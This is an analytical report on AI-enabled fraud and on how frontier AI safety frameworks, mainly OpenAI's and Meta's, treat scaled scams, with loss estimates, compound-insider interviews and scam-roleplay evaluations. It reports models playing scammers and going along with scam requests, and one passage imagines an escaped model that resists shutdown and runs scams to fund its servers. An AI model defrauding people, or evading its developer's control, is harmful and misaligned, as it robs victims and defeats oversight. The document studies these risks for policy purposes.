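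The 61% is almost no evidence about real people, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and told that they were in a simulation. The cost is more informative. All 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side. At that price, a scammer could cover the $15 model bill for a thousand conversations if one person in the thousand sent half of the $70 fee. Real scammers have other costs, such as replacing seller accounts that the marketplace keeps deleting and finding a way to move the money. But conversation used to be expensive enough to make many small scams unprofitable, and Squire's figures suggest that it no longer is. Cheaper conversation would raise m by letting scammers contact more people, even if the models were less persuasive than human scammers.

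### What insiders and developers report

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said that workers used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them, and draft replies from the chat history. Face-swapping for short video calls was also routine.

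Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff took over to extract the money, because managers didn't trust anyone else with that step. Insiders also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for API access to a model. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless forecast full automation and write of its "inevitability", but they give no date. Squire's prices for a three-turn conversation suggest that the cost barrier is falling, though a scam that lasts for weeks needs far more text.

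The 34 interviewees aren't a random sample, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. But if their answers are roughly typical, they support the FBI's suspicion that AI plays a part in many scams whose victims never mention it. Suppose AI had some part in all of the cryptocurrency investment scams reported in 2025, which cost victims $7.2 billion and came mostly from groups like these. If AI raised the takings by 10%, it would account for about $660 million of that loss. If it raised them by 20%, it would account for $1.2 billion. Both figures exclude unreported losses. A small improvement across the whole industry can therefore cost victims more than a large improvement in the few scams where they notice AI.

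Even a modest effect of AI is hard to see in the yearly totals. Losses reported to IC3 grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and losses grew by 21%, 33% and 26% in the following three years. If AI had transformed fraud, we might expect growth to have sped up. The comparison is weak, because cryptocurrency prices, the pandemic and people's willingness to report also affected the totals, and losses might have leveled off without AI. Still, the rise in losses since 2022 is not proof that AI caused it.

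AI developers publish threat reports on the misuse they find on their own services. Mai and colleagues cite cases from Anthropic's August 2025 and OpenAI's October 2025 reports in which offenders used AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing campaigns. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks. These cases are good evidence that criminals use the leading commercial models, because the developers can see what the offenders asked for.

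Developers' reports of misuse are poor evidence of the scale of AI-enabled fraud. OpenAI's count of forty covers malicious networks of all kinds that it found and chose to report, and a network could be three people or a whole compound. A developer can't see offenders who use another company's model or run one on their own computers. It usually can't see how much the victims lost, and it can't know what the offenders would have earned without the model. A rise in the number of cases may mean more crime or better detection. Mai and colleagues add that incident reports rarely identify the model used.

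Scams built on friendship may be especially easy to miss. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used safety filters, including OpenAI's, and the filters flagged none of them. Most of the messages are kind and ordinary, and the harm comes from where the conversation leads. Developers can also spot scam compounds in other ways, such as by patterns in how their accounts behave, so they won't miss all of them. But the published cases probably lean towards offenders whose requests look criminal.

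### What frontier models add

All of this concerns AI in general. Frontier frameworks and SB 53 cover only the most capable models, so the relevant loss is what those models add to the tools that scammers would have anyway. Suppose that voice cloning, face-swapping and freely available language models multiply takings by k on their own, and that adding frontier models brings the total to m. Without the frontier models offenders would have taken L × k/m, so

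loss attributable to frontier models = L × (1 − k/m).

With L at $6.3 billion and m at 3, AI as a whole accounts for $4.2 billion of the loss. If the other tools alone would have doubled the takings (k = 2), frontier models account for $2.1 billion. They account for about $1 billion if k is 2.5 and nothing if k is 3.

For text, the evidence suggests that k is close to m. In the AISI study, the most usable help came from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, as was done here. Among the two uncensored models, 22.5% of answers scored four or more for actionability, against 5.6% across all the models. Larger and newer models did not score consistently higher. AISI's summary of the study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that safety training,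 not capability, determines the risk.

Squire's results support the same conclusion. The five models that played the scam as written, with little or no sign of safety behavior, were Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen. Four of them cost less than half a cent per payment, while Claude Opus cost about 13 cents because it so rarely took the money. A scammer who lost access to every closed model could run this particular fraud just as well and more cheaply.

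The use of ChatGPT in the compounds shows that scammers like a leading company's product, but not that they depend on it. Many open-weight models can also do the tasks they gave it, mainly translating and polishing text. Insiders said that their managers forbade Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, so habit and trust affect the choice as well as quality. The week-long trial doesn't show whether scammers need a leading developer's model either, because its agent ran on two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Gressel and colleagues didn't repeat the test with an open-weight model.

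Much less is known about how much AI-generated voices and faces help criminals. AISI's study covered only text, and the institute warns that images, audio and video may give criminals a different amount of help. In February 2026 AISI announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, to explore the security of voice systems. But a specialized voice cloner is usually not a frontier model as SB 53 defines the term. If cloned voices accounted for most of the loss attributable to AI, this would strengthen the case for regulating voice cloning but do little to show that frontier models are dangerous.

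Measuring AI's share of the loss directly would require human operators, an open-weight model and a frontier model to run the same scam on real people, with real money at stake. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve that for losses of any size. The managers of scam compounds are probably best placed to know the answer, since they set their workers' quotas and decide which targets are worth pursuing.

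## What severity tests do AI companies use, and does fraud pass them?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a severity threshold far above California's $1 billion. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The loss attributable to AI-enabled fraud is probably a few billion dollars a year at most, well below that threshold. But the amount may not be the main obstacle to counting fraud as severe, because OpenAI also asks whether people would feel the harm at once or have no way to remedy it. A slowly growing total of separate thefts fits neither description well.

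Version 2 of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in November 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a coming revision, mainly to bring together new safeguards for training and release. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) kept the three 2025 categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and do not include fraud. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's verdicts, which still use the High and Critical levels.

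### An amount without a period

OpenAI's definition of severe harm contains no single-incident rule, although the separate framework that OpenAI wrote for legal compliance does, with thresholds of $1 billion or more than 50 deaths. The definition also gives no period over which to count the damage. That makes a large difference for a harm that continues year after year. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, this is how long various yearly losses would take to add up to it:

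| Yearly loss, held constant | Amount | Time to reach $200 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | $893 million | 224 years |
| Attributable loss if scams involving AI took $6.3 billion and AI tripled their takings | $4.2 billion | 48 years |
| All losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | $20.9 billion | 10 years |
| Consumer Federation's estimate for all online scams and crimes in 2025 | $148.2 billion | 16 months |
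| FTC's high estimate for all fraud in 2024 | $195.9 billion | Just over a year |

Only the top two rows concern AI. If the $4.2 billion grew by 26% a year, as the FBI's total did in 2025, the running total would pass $200 billion in the twelfth year.

If the test has no time period, almost any steady harm would eventually pass it, and OpenAI can hardly mean that. Readers have to assume a period, and a year is the natural choice because agencies publish fraud losses annually. Measured over a year, AI-enabled fraud is too small by a factor of about 50. OpenAI may also have had single events in mind and thought it unnecessary to say so.

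"Economic damage" is ambiguous too. Theft mostly transfers wealth, so counting only destroyed wealth as "damage" would leave out most of the money lost to fraud. OpenAI's compliance framework avoids this problem by referring to "damages or losses".

Fraud could pass a severity test by causing enough deaths or grave injuries, regardless of financial losses. Of the investment scam victims the FBI warned in 2025, it referred 1% for suicide intervention. The same rate across all 72,984 investment fraud complaints would mean about 730 referrals, and more if we included victims who never complained. But a referral isn't a death, and AI is responsible for at most some of these cases, so this evidence is too weak to show that AI-enabled fraud causes thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

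OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. OpenAI can therefore still close a scammer's account, even though the framework doesn't require the company to test for fraud before release.

### Four criteria that fraud might pass

OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI took some of these ideas from Meta's framework.

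Tracking a risk affects how OpenAI develops and releases its models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it also restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A model equally good at running scams wouldn't trigger any of these measures, because the framework has no threshold for scams.

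Fraud passes OpenAI's test for a plausible risk, which requires the company to be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. In the case of fraud, AI agents would take over the work of finding victims and winning their trust, which occupied 87% of the staff in one scam compound. Each conversation would then cost almost nothing, and gangs would approach many more people. Squire's prices and the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues support the early steps, though nobody has observed the final one, a jump in losses to hundreds of billions. OpenAI can't reasonably insist on seeing that jump first, because it acknowledges that developers may need safeguards against new kinds of harm before anyone has suffered them.

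Whether the risk is measurable is harder to judge. OpenAI wants capability tests whose results "closely track" the potential for severe harm. Researchers can already test how often people comply with an AI agent, how usable a model's criminal advice is, and whether a model will take payment for furniture that doesn't exist. Total losses are hard to estimate from these results because they also depend on how many people the offender can reach and how fast banks react. But the tests for biological weapons have a similar gap. OpenAI checks whether a model can help with five stages of making and releasing a weapon, for example by troubleshooting laboratory work, and has to infer the danger from that. If such tests are good enough for biology, fraud tests are arguably good enough too. Fraud tests also have an advantage, because researchers can safely count the outcome at small scale.

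The severity criterion requires a plausible threat model in which the harm would be severe, so last year's losses can't settle it. What matters is how much AI would have to increase fraud. Take the FTC's two estimates for 2024 as a rough stand-in for a year of American fraud without AI, and call this baseline B. If AI multiplied all takings by m, the additional loss would be

B × (m − 1).

An additional loss of $200 billion in one year would require m to be about 2.0 on the FTC's high estimate (B = $195.9 billion) and about 7.4 on its low one (B = $31.3 billion). Including losses outside the United States would lower the required m.

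A doubling is plausible, since FBI-recorded losses tripled between 2021 and 2025, whatever the cause. A sevenfold increase is much harder to believe, because victims have limited money and banks would surely tighten their controls long before then. Fraud therefore fails on present losses. Whether it could pass in the future is arguable, and depends heavily on how many people with large losses never report them.

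A risk is "net new" only if nobody can currently cause the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. OpenAI includes scale, cost and the type of offender in this comparison. Ordinary fraud clearly fails this test, because gangs were running investment scams by hand in 2021, when the FBI recorded about $7 billion in losses. But the relevant outcome is severe fraud. If 2021 methods never produced an additional $200 billion in losses a year, fraud large enough to be severe would almost certainly be new in scale. It could also be new in cost, at 1.5 cents per conversation.

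The choice of 2021 also makes it easier for fraud to count as net new. For text scams, frontier models seem to add little to what small open-weight models already offer. Those open-weight models didn't exist in 2021, so a comparison with that year's tools makes AI's contribution look much larger. However, OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example, and also requires that the outcome be out of reach "without access to frontier AI". A scammer with a small open-weight model arguably has no frontier AI, and if that scammer can do just as much damage, fraud isn't net new.

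Another part of the framework supports the more generous reading. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm and publicly state that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. So OpenAI already considers other developers' models when it decides how strong its safeguards should be. It would be odd to also treat those models as a reason not to track the risk in the first place. On balance, I would call this criterion arguable.

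### Why slow harm fails the last criterion

The remaining criterion requires that, once the harmful outcome has occurred, either people feel its severe harms immediately or those harms are inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy them.

A single theft easily meets the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, because the money leaves the account in minutes and seldom comes back. But one victim's loss isn't a severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars only when added up across a great many people. That total must then be immediate or irremediable too, because it would be inconsistent to judge severity by the total and timing by a single theft.

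The total isn't immediate. It builds up over months and years, and government agencies publish it as it grows.

It is less clear whether the harm from fraud is irremediable. While losses mount, banks can delay suspicious payments, messaging services can close accounts, and the developer can retrain or withdraw its model. These steps don't help people who have already lost their savings, but they prevent later losses, which would make up most of the total if it took years to accumulate. The options for stopping a dangerous pathogen that is already spreading are much worse.

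Someone who wants fraud in the framework could reply that a feasible remedy does little good if nobody applies it. FBI-recorded losses have risen every year since 2021, even though banks and police know how these scams work. The reply is stronger for open-weight models, because developers can't take back published weights and scammers could use the models indefinitely. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that may call for a new assessment. Even after a release, banks and telephone companies could still act. So fraud fails this criterion in most cases, though this is arguable for open-weight models.

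Gradual harm can in principle pass a severity test. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, and the Critical level for that risk can involve several months of unusually fast progress. OpenAI's concern is that a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration could outpace human oversight and become impossible to correct. A comparable argument for fraud would have to show that the damage eventually becomes permanent, perhaps because cloned voices destroy people's trust in phone calls for good. The loss figures contain no evidence of permanent damage.

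OpenAI's timing criterion matters more for AI-enabled fraud than its dollar threshold. If OpenAI lowered the threshold from $200 billion to $1 billion and changed nothing else, fraud would meet it on the higher estimates but would still fail on timing. If OpenAI kept the $200 billion threshold and dropped the timing criterion, fraud would fail today but could pass later if AI made it grow enough. Growth alone wouldn't satisfy the timing criterion, because losses can get larger and still accumulate slowly.

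The timing criterion therefore does some of the work of a single-incident rule, even though the definition of severe harm doesn't include one.

### Where OpenAI does count volume

OpenAI doesn't apply this preference for sudden harm throughout. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. According to OpenAI, the danger is that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks".

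These are attacks that already happen, carried out more often and with less labor. The concern about fraud is very similar. If an increase in existing attacks is reason enough to track hacking, fraud can't be left out just because it is old and consists of many small crimes. But OpenAI would have grounds to track hacking even if volume didn't worry it, because the abilities that let a criminal attack a thousand small companies might also help someone shut down a power grid, and romance scams have no equivalent worst case.

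OpenAI says that in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since.

OpenAI's High level for biology also mentions frequency, because OpenAI is concerned that terrorist attacks with known agents would become more likely and more common. But a single biological attack could kill thousands of people, so this is weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to add up small harms.

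The clearest evidence is in the framework's list of "Research Categories", areas where OpenAI thinks severe harm is possible but is still working out the threat models and tests. One of them, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and to commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". Under this definition, OpenAI would add together all the crimes of one self-sustaining system, however small each was.

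Fraud is an obvious candidate for those crimes, because the entry excludes harm that relies on abilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. A model that had escaped its developer's control might run scams to pay for its servers. At $1,000 per victim, it would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion in damage, and all of those thefts would count together under this entry. If human gangs used the same model to commit the same 200 million thefts, no category in the framework would cover them.

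A model that resists shutdown is dangerous in ways that a gang's chatbot isn't, and nobody can arrest it. Those are good reasons to use different safeguards in the two cases, but not to count many small losses as severe harm only when a model, rather than a person, is in charge.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, an ability that scammers depend on, and the company assessed its models for it before release. Version 2 of the framework ended these assessments.

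OpenAI's first reason was its belief that many of the problems with persuasive AI need society-wide solutions, and it points to its work on standards and state laws for showing where digital content came from. Its second was that it had concluded persuasion risks don't fit the criteria for inclusion, though it didn't specify which ones they fail. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

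Almost all of this concerns politics. Only the misuse investigations would clearly apply to scammers, and they begin after the model is in use. OpenAI seems to have made the decision with elections and propaganda in mind, and neither document covers what it would mean for fraud.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports experts' reactions. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organization that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to individuals, such as children and people who know little about AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower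 priority just as their systems came close to posing them.

Radsch's point is correct, but it is an objection to the definition of severe harm, which requires harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bogen's warning would be stronger with evidence that OpenAI's models were approaching the old persuasion threshold when the company dropped it.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found the change reasonable. The researcher thought terms of service were an adequate way to deal with persuasion, because it is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or hacking. This reasoning fits political persuasion better than fraud. The ability to spread a conspiracy theory is much the same as the ability to talk someone out of one, and Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and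 MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question such theories. But nobody benefits from paying a fake tax inspector, and an experimenter can count how many people agree to pay. OpenAI could have dropped political persuasion for the researcher's reasons and kept a narrower category for financial deception.

OpenAI has since added a related category, "harmful manipulation", to its compliance framework. OpenAI describes the category mostly in terms of influence operations and election interference, and calls its approach exploratory.

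### What other developers' thresholds cover

The best comparison between companies covers cybersecurity, the category closest to fraud. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Only Meta's entry names large-scale fraud as an outcome in itself.

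For the others, the table shows how much harm each threshold requires, over what period, and whether from one event or many. It also includes OpenAI's general definition of severe harm for comparison.

| Threshold | Amount of harm | Period | One event or many? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Open, but the timing criterion favors sudden harm |
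| OpenAI, High cyber | None | None | Many: the stated risk includes a higher volume of attacks |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | None; attacks must be "destructive" | None | Open |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | "Severe scale", with no figure | None | Open; "expected harm" could cover many attacks |
| Microsoft, High cyber | None; attacks must be "highly disruptive or destructive" | None | Open |
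| Amazon, cyber | None | None | Open |

Apart from OpenAI's definition, these are capability thresholds, not severity thresholds. A company could define a severity threshold elsewhere in its framework, so the missing figures don't prove that it has none. But without those figures, adding up losses can't show whether fraud meets the cyber threshold.

Anthropic's threshold is the ability to greatly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding chains of unknown software flaws, writing complex malware or organizing large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Amazon's threshold is the ability to help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. A scammer who texts a victim every day for three months does none of these things. The fraud wouldn't meet either threshold even if it took a trillion dollars, because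 both are defined by the offender's technique.

Google DeepMind's wording leaves more room. Its threshold is enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a sum over possibilities. If offenders make n attempts, each with probability p of success and damage d, then

expected harm = n × p × d.

A model that increases the number of attempts tenfold raises expected harm as much as one that makes each successful attack ten times as damaging, so this threshold could in principle cover diffuse harm. But the phrase "high impact" seems to apply to each attack separately, which would exclude most scams regardless of their combined harm.

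Microsoft comes closest to naming fraud, but ranks it fairly low among its four cyber levels. At Medium, a model helps low-skilled people carry out simple spoofing, phishing or social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) by automating parts of the job. At High, it gives meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model that ran a whole phishing campaign by itself would go beyond Medium, which covers only partial automation, but wouldn't clearly reach High, because phishing isn't destructive in itself. Microsoft's levels rise with the difficulty and force of an attack and don't take into account the number of victims.

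According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to test, while future risks are too uncertain to estimate reliably. A threshold for risk itself, defined by probability and severity, would more directly measure what people care about. The Forum's reasoning is persuasive when applied to biological weapons, which have caused few deaths so far and leave developers with almost no record to work from. It is weaker for fraud, because agencies have long published yearly losses. A developer could check its forecasts against those figures, though it would still struggle to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

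### How developers choose a worst case

The harms a framework covers depend partly on which scenarios its writers considered. According to the Frontier Model Forum, threat modeling for cyber risks usually begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or serious economic damage from data breaches. Companies can identify these outcomes by studying past catastrophic cyberattacks, asking experts, or holding workshops with AI and security researchers. They should then write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

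The report's historical examples are NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware from 2017, and the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Fraud has no comparable list of events with names and dates. An expert who had to name the worst theft of 2025 might well pick the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit, although victims of ordinary scams reported losing more than ten times as much that year. The standard tools are also better suited to single events. Security specialists often use a "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack, which describes one operation well but not a million of them.

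This is only a tendency of the method, and companies can still include fraud. A developer could write a scenario in which one model doubles the scam industry's revenue within a year, and estimate the damage as it would for any other scenario. The Forum also advises companies to look for the bottlenecks that hold offenders back and to ask whether AI would remove them. That advice suits fraud well, because much of the work in a scam compound is typing, which AI could do.

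The Forum's account of whom AI helps fits fraud less well. Most thresholds concern whether a model would let people with little skill do what used to require an expert, and they barely cover skilled and well-funded offenders. The managers of a scam compound aren't novices, and AI mainly lowers their labor costs.

As of February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed as an open question how to define two kinds of uplift, a distinction that directly affects how diffuse harm is assessed. Uplift could be cumulative, with a model helping a whole population of novices enough to tip the balance against defenders, or it could help a single actor carry out one very large attack. Suppose one model enables 10,000 people to steal an extra $100,000 each, and another enables one person to steal an extra $1 billion. The total is the same, but a developer that looks only at how much a model helps any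 one offender would find the second model 10,000 times as dangerous, while a developer that adds up the help across all users would find them equally dangerous.

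## Why does Meta count scaled fraud as a catastrophic outcome?

Meta listed fraud as a catastrophic outcome in February 2025 and has kept it on the list, but gives no reason in either version of its framework. Its criteria are almost the same as OpenAI's, yet fraud is not one of OpenAI's tracked risks, so the criteria alone don't determine whether a framework covers fraud. Meta's method does make fraud easier to include, because it starts from the harm rather than from a hacking technique.

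### The outcome called "Cyber 3"

Meta lists three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity. The first two concern breaking into networks and exploiting unknown software flaws, and the third, Cyber 3, is fraud. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) defined Cyber 3 as "widespread economic damage" to individuals or corporations through "scaled long form fraud and scams". The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, changed nearly every part of the entry.

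| Part of the entry | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Widespread economic damage | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Crimes | Fraud and scams | Fraud, extortion and scams |
| Examples | Pig butchering | Pig butchering, phishing, baiting, impersonation |
| What AI automates | The whole scam, from grooming the victim to moving the money | Any of several stages, which now include choosing victims and writing messages |
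| Point of comparison | Prices on the black market | Cost and time without frontier AI |
| Enabling capabilities | Planning and carrying out long tasks with software tools | Moving and laundering money at scale; running tens of thousands of accounts |

Pig butchering is the offenders' name for the long investment scams that the FBI describes. Baiting means luring the victim with a tempting offer.

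In 2025, Cyber 3 was the only one of the three cyber outcomes whose definition named a harm. The other two described technical feats, such as breaking into a fully patched corporate network. In 2026, all three definitions include the same phrase about casualties and financial loss. This shared wording probably explains why the fraud entry mentions casualties, though nothing else in it concerns death or injury.

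Unlike the earlier "widespread", "significant" does not directly describe diffuse harm. One company that lost $500 million would presumably meet the new wording. Whether ten million people who lost $50 each would is less clear, since none of them has lost a significant sum. The rest of the entry suggests that Meta does add losses together. Its scenario is about "significantly scaled scam flows", and it warns that automated accounts could let offenders target victims all over the world at once. But Meta doesn't set an amount or a period, or specify whether to count one gang's takings or the whole industry's.

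The change to what AI automates may matter more. The 2025 scenario required AI to run a scam from end to end, which none of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had seen. Under the 2026 scenario, AI needs to automate only some stages, if doing so makes scams much cheaper or faster. Workers in the compounds already use chatbots every day for some of those stages, so the open question is how much cheaper or faster their work has become.

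### From outcome to threshold

Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led", whereas Anthropic's and Amazon's cyber thresholds describe an attacker's technique. Meta first names an outcome it wants to prevent, in this case large losses through scaled scams. Company staff and outside experts then work out a threat scenario, a chain of events that might be enough to produce that outcome. They use the scenario to identify the enabling capabilities, which are what a model would need to be able to do, such as open accounts that pass identity checks. Finally, Meta tests the model for those capabilities and assigns it a risk level.

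Meta argues for this order on the grounds that outcomes stay the same while capabilities change. Fraud fits this pattern, because a scammer who switches from typed messages to cloned voices still wants the victim's savings.

A model is "high risk" if its deployment could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, meaning that it could be a "material factor" in the outcome. Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards shown to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if its development alone could contribute to a scenario, or if its deployment would uniquely enable one and no safeguard could prevent that.

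In 2025, a model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without it. Fraud could hardly ever meet that test, because a gang that loses access to one model can use another. The high level required only "significant uplift". Its label changed from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026. The practice changed less than the wording, since Meta already planned in 2025 to add safeguards until a high-risk model counted as moderate.

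Meta also changed its "net new" criterion. In 2025 an outcome was net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools. Open-weight models came to count as existing tools as they spread, so fraud might eventually have dropped off the list because so many models could help with it. Meta now excludes general-purpose AI from the tools it uses for comparison, which removes that problem.

The fraud scenario, however, has a different baseline. It compares costs with what they would be without "Frontier AI", a term Meta reserves for new models it is developing. Read literally, that definition puts every older open-weight model in the baseline. Fraud could then stay on the list for years without Meta ever finding that one of its models adds enough to count.

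### Bottlenecks instead of pass marks

Meta publishes score thresholds for the two hacking outcomes. It first tests the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a security flaw. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If it solves fewer than 75% of the simple challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't deploy it before running harder tests. A complete attack on a realistic corporate network that sets off no standard alarms would confirm the high rating, for example, as would a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

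Under Meta's procedure for Cyber 3, its staff and outside experts study the scam industry to find the largest bottlenecks, then ask whether AI could remove them. Meta promises to build a test and set a threshold for each capability that could, but the framework gives no number for any of these thresholds. The only figure in the entry, "tens of thousands" of accounts, is part of an example.

Looking for bottlenecks is a sensible way to study fraud. Suppose a scam has n stages, and a gang can take cᵢ victims a month through stage i. The number it can take through the whole scam is

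min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

If the gang can talk to 1,000 victims a month but launder the money of only 300, a chatbot that triples the number of conversations adds nothing to its income, while a tool that doubles its laundering capacity doubles that income. This could be why the enabling capabilities in the 2026 version involve money and accounts rather than persuasion. The formula leaves out cost, though. Conversation takes up much of the labor in a scam compound, so a chatbot could replace some of the workers, and the managers could spend the savings on more laundering. Meta's scenario covers this possibility because it includes lower cost as well as larger scale.

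Without a numerical threshold for fraud, Meta can decide what counts as dangerous after it has seen the results. In its defense, a threshold is harder to set for fraud, which has no established test, than for capture-the-flag contests, which have records of human performance. A badly chosen number could also be worse than none. But Meta could give a rough number and revise it later, as it does for loss of control, where its example threshold is a minimum score of 40% on MASK, a test of honesty.

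### Months-long scams and a rule about sudden harm

Like OpenAI, Meta requires a harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. In 2026 Meta added that some catastrophic harms don't meet its criteria, for example because they "unfold gradually" or because people can partly remedy them. It leaves those harms to its other safety processes.

Cyber 3 looks like such a harm. Its definition specifies "long form" fraud, and its first example is a scam in which offenders may spend months on one victim. The harm can also be partly remedied, because banks sometimes freeze stolen money in time.

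One way to reconcile the entry with the rule is to assume that Meta measures time only from when the total harm becomes catastrophic, by which point the victims have already felt their losses. But then any accumulated harm would satisfy the rule, including a year's road deaths, and the sentence about gradual harm would exclude almost nothing.

Meta might instead be thinking of a sudden jump in the number of scams. A gang with tens of thousands of automated accounts could run its slow scams in parallel and collect from all the victims at about the same time. If 20,000 accounts each caught one person, and each person lost $118,500, the mean loss in investment complaints to the FBI, the gang would take about $2.4 billion in the time one scam takes now. That is much faster than losses usually grow, though calling a few months "instantaneous" still stretches the word.

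Meta's text best supports the reading that scaled fraud is catastrophic because its harm could be "irremediable". In Meta's example, AI moves money through chains of wallets and bank accounts and adapts to anti-money-laundering controls. It could do this faster than banks can respond, leaving victims with no remedy. This would explain why Meta made moving money an enabling capability in the same version that excluded partly remediable harms. If this reading is right, laundering is also the most important capability to test.

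A more mundane explanation is that nobody checked the new sentence against the old entry. The entry dates from 2025 and the sentence from 2026, and Meta says only that it "seeks" to consider risks that meet all four criteria. Meta isn't strict about timing elsewhere, either. The emerging dangers it is still studying include a loss of human oversight that "can be gradual".

Meta promises to justify changes to the framework in a change log, but the log for 2026 has no entry on Cyber 3. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement of the new version, doesn't mention fraud or scams. Meta may have included fraud because it knows the problem better than other developers do, since it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers meet victims and buy advertisements. This is a guess about its motive, and it wouldn't make Cyber 3 consistent with the rule.

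### What Meta tested

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 covers the first model in Meta's current family. For the report, a firm called Charlemagne Labs analyzed the economics of the main kinds of scam, including pig butchering and targeted phishing, and found several bottlenecks that AI might remove. The largest were in tasks other than talking to the victim, such as hacking and gathering information about targets.

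Meta nevertheless chose a conversation test as its dedicated measure for fraud, partly because no other test covered that skill. It argued that its hacking tests, and general tests of web search and computer use, could serve as proxies for some of the other skills. None of the cybersecurity tests it lists covers moving money or running accounts, the two capabilities it had named in the framework three weeks earlier.

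In the conversation test, which Charlemagne Labs also designed, the model plays a scammer who tries to get someone to click a link, install software or do something similar. A second model plays the victim, with secret instructions to be skeptical. There are 852 scenarios. A third model rates how believable the scammer is (B), how consistent (C), and for how much of the conversation it stays plausible (T), each from 0 to 100. The score is the geometric mean,

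(B × C × T)^(1/3).

A scammer rated 70 for belief and consistency that stays plausible for two turns out of five (T = 40) would score 58. Muse Spark scored about that, slightly above four open-weight models:

| Model | Score | Share of requests it went along with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark, without system guardrails | 57.3 | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0 | 92.3% |
| GLM-5 | 52.5 | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 | 47.2 | 98.8% |
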